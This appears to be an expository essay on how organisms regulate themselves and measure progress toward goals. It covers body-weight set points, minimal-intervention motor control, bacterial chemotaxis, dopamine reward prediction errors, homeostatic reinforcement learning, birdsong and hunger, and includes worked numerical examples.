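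This arithmetic also weakens a popular argument for set points, that people who lose weight on a diet tend to regain it. If the same person diets down to 60 kg and then goes back to eating 2,400 kcal, they burn only 2,200 at that weight, so they will return to 70 kg without any drive to reach it. It would be better evidence for a set point if they ate more after the diet than before it, or burned less than other people of 60 kg with a similar build and way of life.

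A third model combines the other two. It has a lower and an upper limit at which the body resists further change, and between them weight settles according to circumstances. With limits of 60 and 90 kg, the person in the example could drift from 70 to 80 kg without resistance. On 3,000 kcal a day they would be heading for 100 kg, but the body would start to resist at 90 kg. The two-threshold body behaves much the same way between 36.8 and 37.2 °C. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* found no consensus on which of the three models is right. It adds that where food is plentiful, surroundings and culture may hide whatever biological control there is, which makes people in rich countries a poor test of the models.

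Evolutionary reasoning counts against a single fixed target, but it doesn't settle whether regulation needs a stored target and a comparison. *Fatness and fitness* explains that a good feeding strategy often has a critical level of reserves, below which the animal tries to gain more. The best critical level varies with the season. When food becomes more plentiful, this level may rise or fall, depending on the details of the supply.

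### Movement without a stored path

Skilled movement raises the same question. Someone reaching for a cup might store a desired path for the hand and correct every departure from it. Todorov's *Optimality principles in sensorimotor control* recounts that many theories did start by working out the best path in advance, and that they tended to ignore sensory feedback. These theories have trouble explaining how people repeatedly achieve the same result with movements that are rarely the same in detail.

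Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan proposed an alternative in *Optimal feedback control as a theory of motor coordination* (2002). In their theory, the nervous system uses a rule that turns its current estimate of the situation into the next command, without a desired path. The best rule corrects a deviation only if it threatens the task. They call this the *minimal intervention principle* in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*.

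A two-finger task shows why it is better to leave some deviations alone than to correct them all. The fingers must press on a plate with a total force of 10 newtons, and they usually press with 5 each. If they press with 7 and 3, they depart from the usual pattern, but the total is right and nothing needs correcting. If they press with 7 and 4, the total is 1 newton too high. A controller that stored "5 and 5" would change the forces by −2 and +1 newtons. The minimal correction is −0.5 newtons for each finger, which leaves them at 6.5 and 3.5.

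The smaller correction takes less effort and is more accurate, because large commands to the muscles are noisier than small ones. If the random error in each change is typically a tenth of its size, restoring "5 and 5" adds an error of about 0.22 newtons to the total, while the minimal correction adds about 0.07. The first controller therefore makes the total force less reliable by correcting a difference that did not matter.

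Todorov and Jordan supported the theory with experiments on a range of movements. In one task, people moved a hand through a series of targets, and their paths varied less at the targets than in between. This pattern would not be expected if people followed a stored path and corrected deviations equally strongly all along it. They could still be following a stored path if they corrected more strongly near the targets, but then the task, not the path, would determine which deviations they corrected.

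In the formal version, Todorov and Jordan describe the body and its surroundings at each moment by a list of numbers, *x*, which might include the position and speed of the hand. The commands are *u*. The controller never has direct access to *x*. It receives noisy signals from the senses and has to estimate *x* from them. The best rule is the one that keeps the expected total of this cost as low as possible over the whole movement:

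*x*ᵀ*Qx* + *u*ᵀ*Ru*

The first term penalises states that are bad for the task, and the second penalises effort. The table of numbers *Q* specifies which deviations matter. For the two fingers, *Q* would penalise a wrong total force but not how the fingers divide it.

The theory does not need a stored path, but it still needs an estimate of the current state and a cost function to minimise. The controller can work without containing that function, though. When two fingers must press with a total of 10 newtons, the minimal correction for each finger is half the difference between 10 and the current total, or 5 minus half the total. Someone who had only ever pressed with 10 newtons could have learned the second formula from practice, and would then have no stored 10 to compare with the total. But if they can switch to 12 newtons as soon as they are asked, something in them must be able to change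 the 5 to a 6.

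## How agents come to measure how well they are doing

A person told to press with 12 newtons instead of 10 has a number to aim for. A bacterium searching for food has no target concentration of sugar, because more is usually better. It finds its way by comparing the current concentration with recent ones.

*E. coli* swims in roughly straight runs, separated by tumbles that leave it pointing in a random direction. It can't steer, but it tumbles less often while the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising. Runs towards the source therefore last longer than runs away from it, and the cell gradually drifts towards the source.

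The cell tumbles more often when an internal signal is more active. Attractive chemicals make the signal less active, but it then recovers. Without this recovery, a cell in rich surroundings would hardly ever tumble, even while swimming away from the source. The signal recovers because one enzyme attaches methyl groups to the cell's receptors, which makes the signal more active, and another enzyme removes them more slowly when the signal is less active. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cell attaches 3 groups a second and removes them at a rate of 6 a second multiplied by the signal's activity. The rates are equal when the activity is 0.5. If sugar lowers the activity to 0.3, the cell removes only 1.8 groups a second, so groups build up until the activity returns to 0.5.

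As *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations* recounts, Yi and colleagues showed in 2000 that integral feedback causes this return to the same activity in any constant surroundings. The number of methyl groups acts as a running total of past errors, like the output of the heater with integral control. The target of 0.5 is the ratio of the two rates, so no part of the cell needs to store it.

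Recovery takes time, so the activity is below 0.5 while the concentration rises and above 0.5 while it falls. According to *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology*, the cell responds to proportional changes, so a rise from 100 to 110 units has about the same effect as a rise from 1,000 to 1,100. The speed of recovery determines how far back in time the cell's comparison goes. A cell that recovered almost at once would react to random fluctuations, while a very slow one would compare its surroundings with a place it left long ago. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* finds that the cell must filter out some noise to navigate well, and predicts that more of the enzyme that attaches methyl groups will speed up recovery.

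### Which of these is the bacterium's goal?

The cell keeps its signal near a fixed level but does not regulate the sugar around it. This does not show that a steady signal is the cell's goal, as an error-control theorist might conclude, because the cell restores the signal by changing its receptors, not by swimming. A cell stuck to a glass slide could do the same. If swimming served to keep the signal steady, the best place for the cell would be plain water, where the sugar concentration never changes.

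A bacterium's signal can also stay away from its resting level while the cell is successfully climbing a chemical gradient. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that a cell's own movements change what it senses next, which can put its sensors in a different state from their resting one. So it makes more sense to treat moving up the gradient as the goal of the cell's behaviour, and steady activity as a target within the machinery that makes this behaviour possible.

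The cell measures only whether conditions are getting better or worse. Once it has adapted, it tumbles about as often in rich broth as in plain water. If it is near a small peak in concentration and a much higher peak is further away, no state of the cell varies with how much higher that peak is.

### Better or worse than expected

An animal that learns can compare what it gets with what it expected. The *reward prediction error*, δ, is the reward received, *r*, minus the predicted reward, *V*:

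δ = *r* − *V*

The animal then adds a fraction α of the error to its prediction. If a rat expects 2 pellets from a lever and gets 6, the error is 4. With α at 0.5, it expects 4 pellets next time.

*A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* calls the prediction a reference for the reward, since the same reward gives a positive error after a low prediction and a negative error after a high one. A reward prediction error changes this reference, unlike a thermostat's error signal, which changes the room but not the setting.

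A prediction error also doesn't measure the distance from the best available outcome. Suppose a rat expects 3 pellets from the left lever and gets 3. The error is zero, even if the right lever would have delivered 10. If the rat expects nothing from the right lever and always chooses the lever with the higher prediction, it will never discover this. If it tries the right lever once, the error is 10 and its prediction for that lever rises to 5. It now prefers the right lever because 5 is more than 3, without calculating that it had been missing out on 7 pellets each time it chose the left.

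Rewards often come some time after the first sign of them. *Temporal-difference learning* handles this by including the predicted value of the situation the animal has just entered, *V*(*s*′), as well as that of the situation it has left, *V*(*s*):

δ = *r* + *V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)

The best-known evidence that brains compute something like this comes from recordings of dopamine neurons in monkeys, which Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, discusses. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues gave the monkeys fruit juice about a second after a cue such as a light. If the juice is worth 1 and the monkey has learned that the cue predicts it, the formula gives these errors:

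| Event | *r* | *V*(*s*′) | *V*(*s*) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without a cue | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| The cue appears | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Juice arrives after the cue | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No juice arrives after the cue | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The neurons followed the same pattern. They fired more when juice arrived without a cue and when the cue appeared. They did not respond to juice that the cue had predicted, and they fired less than usual when the predicted juice did not arrive.

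### What a prediction error is about

Shea argues that reward prediction errors are *metarepresentations*, which represent the content of other representations. For example, saying that the price on a tag is lower than last week's is a comment on the tag's content, unlike saying that the tag came from a cheap printer. According to Shea, a reward prediction error has the descriptive content that the animal's prediction differs from the reward it just received by a certain amount. It also has the directive content that the prediction should go up or down in proportion. Pain and Mann extend this argument to the error signals in predictive theories of the brain.

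One could reply that a mechanism can monitor and adjust another without representing its content. Carruthers, in *Two Concepts of Metacognition*, distinguishes controlling a mental process from representing it, and complains that researchers often conflate the two. Proust (2019) argues that agents can reliably monitor their own thinking without representing their mental states as mental states. On this view, a prediction error might raise or lower a stored quantity without being about what that quantity represents.

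Shea can accept much of this, because he requires only that the signal's correctness depend on what the prediction represents, not that the animal have a concept of a prediction. Suppose a lever has delivered 5 pellets on average, but a fault in the rat's memory has left its prediction at 3. When the lever delivers 5, the error signal is +2. The signal would be false if it meant "this was 2 more than the lever usually delivers", but true if it meant "the prediction was 2 too low", and raising the prediction would be the right response. The second reading better explains why the signal is useful, which supports Shea.

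The case depends on what the error signal is for, since correlations alone would not be enough. Sebastián and Artiga, in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?*, argue that purely statistical theories of content cannot distinguish a state that represents another representation from one that another representation regularly causes. Revising the stored prediction helps the rat only because the level of neural activity that stores it stands for a number of pellets. This is a reply to a critic who could say that the prediction is a level of neural activity and the error signal is about that level.

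If Shea is right, animals do represent a gap, but it is the gap between what they predicted and what they got. This gap can be zero even when they are doing badly.

### Reward as the closing of a gap

The formulas for prediction error take the reward as given, without explaining why juice counts as a reward or why it is worth more to a thirsty monkey. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive reward from the needs of the body. They define an animal's *drive*, *D*, by how far its internal state is from a set point:

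*D* = (Σ |*s* − *h*|^*n*)^(1/*m*)

Here *h* is the current level of a bodily variable, such as glucose, *s* is its set point, and the sum covers all the variables. The numbers *n* and *m* determine how steeply drive grows with distance. The reward for an outcome is the drive before it minus the drive after it.

If *n* is 4, *m* is 2, and only one variable is off target, drive is the square of that variable's distance from its set point. Suppose the set point for energy is 10 units and an animal has 6, so its drive is 16. Eating 2 units raises its energy to 8 and lowers its drive to 4, which gives a reward of 12. Eating 2 more brings its energy to 10 and its drive to 0, which gives a reward of only 4. Eating another 2 takes its energy to 12 and raises its drive back to 4, which gives a reward of −4.

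Needs also compete. If the same animal is also 4 units short of water, the first helping of food reduces its drive from about 22.6 to 16.5. The food is now worth about 6 instead of 12, although the animal is just as short of energy. Keramati and Gutkin cite real cases, such as hunger suppressing sexual behaviour.

The model connects seeking reward with staying near the set point only if the animal values early rewards more than later ones. An animal that goes from 6 units to 8 and then 10 earns 12 + 4 = 16. One that first drops to 4 and then eats enough to reach 10 loses 20 and gains 36, for the same total. If each step's delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth, the direct route is worth 15.6 and the detour 12.4. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with such discounting, the behaviour that earns the most reward also keeps the total discounted drive lowest.

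An animal has a reason to learn to act before a deviation occurs. In one experiment, animals received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop shrank over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters presented the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. They had evidently learned to warm themselves in response to the cue. A simulated animal learned the same response because it led to smaller deviations later.

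### Where the set point comes from

Keramati and Gutkin treat the set point as fixed and suggest that evolution determines it, along with the values of *n* and *m*. The animal learns which actions bring it closer to the set point. In one simulation, an agent started 30 units from its set point, with no knowledge of the effects of its actions, and could move one unit either way at each step. In a million steps it never went more than 40 units from the set point. Moves away from the set point soon brought a penalty, so the agent learned to turn back without having to experience a fatal state. It could learn this only because it already had a measure that rated those moves as worse.

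The body need not store the set point in the formula. Keramati and Gutkin note that if a variable settles where opposing processes balance, one can write a drive function that is lowest at that point. The animal would then behave as if it had a set point. But if its brain uses falls in drive as rewards, something in the brain must vary with those falls. A hunger signal that weakens as the animal's energy recovers could do this without a separate comparison to a set point.

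Behaviour alone may not reveal where the set point is. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus to the reward for very tasty food. If each helping provides 2 units of energy and the bonus is 4, a helping that takes the animal from 10 units to 12 leaves it no better or worse off overall. Without the bonus, the animal would behave the same way if its set point had risen from 10 to 11, or if it underestimated its energy store by 1 unit. So an observer who sees it overeating cannot tell whether the cause is its target, its measurement or its liking for the food.

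Keramati and Gutkin propose a way to test whether animals aim at a set point or only try to stay above a lower limit. In their simulation, an animal pressed a lever for 1 gram of food, and after an hour the portion shrank to an eighth of a gram. An animal that pressed whenever it fell below the limit went straight from a slow, steady rate of pressing to a faster one. An animal that tried to stay close to a set point waited as long as usual, was still well short of it after the first small portion, and pressed in a burst to catch up. A burst in real animals would be evidence that they aim higher than the limit at which they start to eat. It would not prove that they have a single best level, because an animal that started eating at one threshold and stopped at a higher one would also catch up in a burst.

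### Estimating the gap by taste

The body takes time to absorb food and water, so Keramati and Gutkin propose that taste and other sensations in the mouth provide an early estimate of how much a meal will reduce drive. They use this to explain an experiment in which thirsty birds could peck a key for water. Birds that received the water in the mouth learned to peck and then stopped as their thirst was satisfied. Birds that received the same amount directly into the stomach never learned to peck the key, although the water met the same need.

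When the birds received water by both routes, the total amount determined when they stopped. The animal therefore seems to learn what is worth doing from an estimate, and to judge when it has had enough from the actual effect on its body. The estimate can be wrong. Saccharin has no calories, but in this model an animal works for it because its sweetness predicts a reduction in hunger that never comes. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the same theory to dopamine responses to salt, which depend on both the taste and the animal's need for sodium.

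### Learning what food is worth when hungry

In Keramati and Gutkin's formula, food becomes more valuable as soon as the animal's energy store falls. Rats do not always adjust this quickly. Dickinson and Balleine's rats kept working for food they no longer needed until they had eaten it while not hungry. In 1992 Balleine found a similar delay when rats went from not hungry to hungry. He trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for food, then made them hungry and tested them without rewards. Hunger made them press more only if they had previously eaten that food while hungry.

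These rats don't quite match either of the two kinds of learner that Keramati and Gutkin describe. One kind predicts the outcome of an action and calculates how much it would reduce the present drive, so it would press more as soon as it was hungry, without tasting the food again. The other kind stores a value for each action in each state of the body, so it would have to press the lever while hungry to learn that pressing was now worth more. The rats only needed to eat the food. They seem to have learned how valuable the food was when they were hungry, and then combined that with what they knew about the lever.

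A later paper, *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, extends Keramati and Gutkin's theory to explain how the body's state changes values an animal has already learned. Balleine's result suggests that this change sometimes happens only after further experience. A rat can be short of energy, and have brain signals that vary with the shortage, before the shortage affects how hard it works for a particular food.

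### A learned standard for song

Some goals have no obvious link to a bodily variable. Keramati and Gutkin accept that their theory does not yet cover social rewards or the appeal of novelty. De Font Reaulx contrasts the view that reward comes from innate reinforcers, such as food, with the view that it comes from achieving goals acquired during life, such as truth or the well-being of one's children.

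Birdsong shows how an animal can acquire a standard. A young male zebra finch learns his song by imitating his father and practises it thousands of times. Hill and colleagues describe recordings by Duffy and colleagues (2022), in which dopamine neurons were more active when a bird's song came closer to the one he had learned from his father. The bird received no food or other external reward for singing well, so Hill and colleagues conclude that his brain evaluates each attempt against an internal standard. Such a standard is useful because the song's effect on a mate comes too late to guide practice.

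The neurons may signal whether a song was better or worse than expected, rather than simply how far it was from that standard. In a 2016 study, Vikram Gadagkar and colleagues distorted what finches heard of their own singing by sometimes playing a sound over a particular syllable. Dopamine neurons became less active after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was left undistorted, they became more active than usual, although the bird had only sung his normal song. This suggests that the brain scores the song against the learned model, then compares that score with the one it expected. A bird that usually scores 6 out of 10 would get a positive signal for a 7, even though he is still 3 short of a perfect copy.

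Skilled work does not always require comparison with a model of the finished product. Hill and colleagues predict that female zebra finches make this comparison when they modify nests that males have started, but nobody has tested this. Birds might also build good nests by following simple rules about what to do next.

### What hunger adds

A person who is short of energy usually feels hungry, but it is unclear whether this feeling is a report that energy is too low, a command to eat, or both. Philosophers disagree in a similar way about pleasure and pain. Some think an unpleasant feeling represents something as bad, while others think it is a command, such as "less of this!"

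Behaviour does not settle whether hunger is a report that the body needs food or a command to eat. Someone who always eats at noon may feel hungry then despite a large breakfast at eleven, and they can ignore the feeling and keep working whether it is a false report or a pointless command. If hunger is both a report and a command, that would explain why it seems both to inform people and to push them.

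A feeling could also measure progress. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, one could identify hunger with the level of drive and the pleasure of eating with a fall in drive. The animal with 6 units of energy would be very hungry and get a lot of pleasure from its first helping. At 10 units it would feel neither hunger nor pleasure from eating. This fits the fact that people usually enjoy a meal most while they are still hungry, though the model itself does not describe experience.

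In Carver and Scheier's theory, people feel good when they progress faster than some standard. This comparison looks more like a prediction error, but it differs from one when people expect to fall short of the standard. Suppose a student needs to write three pages a day to meet a deadline, but expects from experience to write two. If she writes two, her prediction error is zero, but she is still behind the pace she needs. The theory implies that she will feel bad if that pace is her standard. Many students would recognise the feeling, which suggests that at least some feelings depend on what people require of themselves and not just on what they expect.

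Pleasure differs from a prediction error, since a good dinner can be enjoyable even when it is exactly as good as expected. The monkey recordings count against the once popular idea that dopamine simply signals pleasure, because the neurons did not respond to juice the monkeys expected. Hill and colleagues report that researchers distinguish "liking" a food, which they judge in animals by facial expressions, from "wanting" it, which means giving priority to getting it.

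Research on incentive learning suggests a more specific role for feelings. Dickinson and Balleine have proposed that feelings connect the body's needs with an animal's goals. On this view, a hungry rat learns that food has become more valuable by eating some and enjoying it more than before. This explains why the rats had to taste the food first. It doesn't establish that they felt anything, because an unfelt signal would lead to the same pressing if it raised the food's value whenever a hungry rat ate it.
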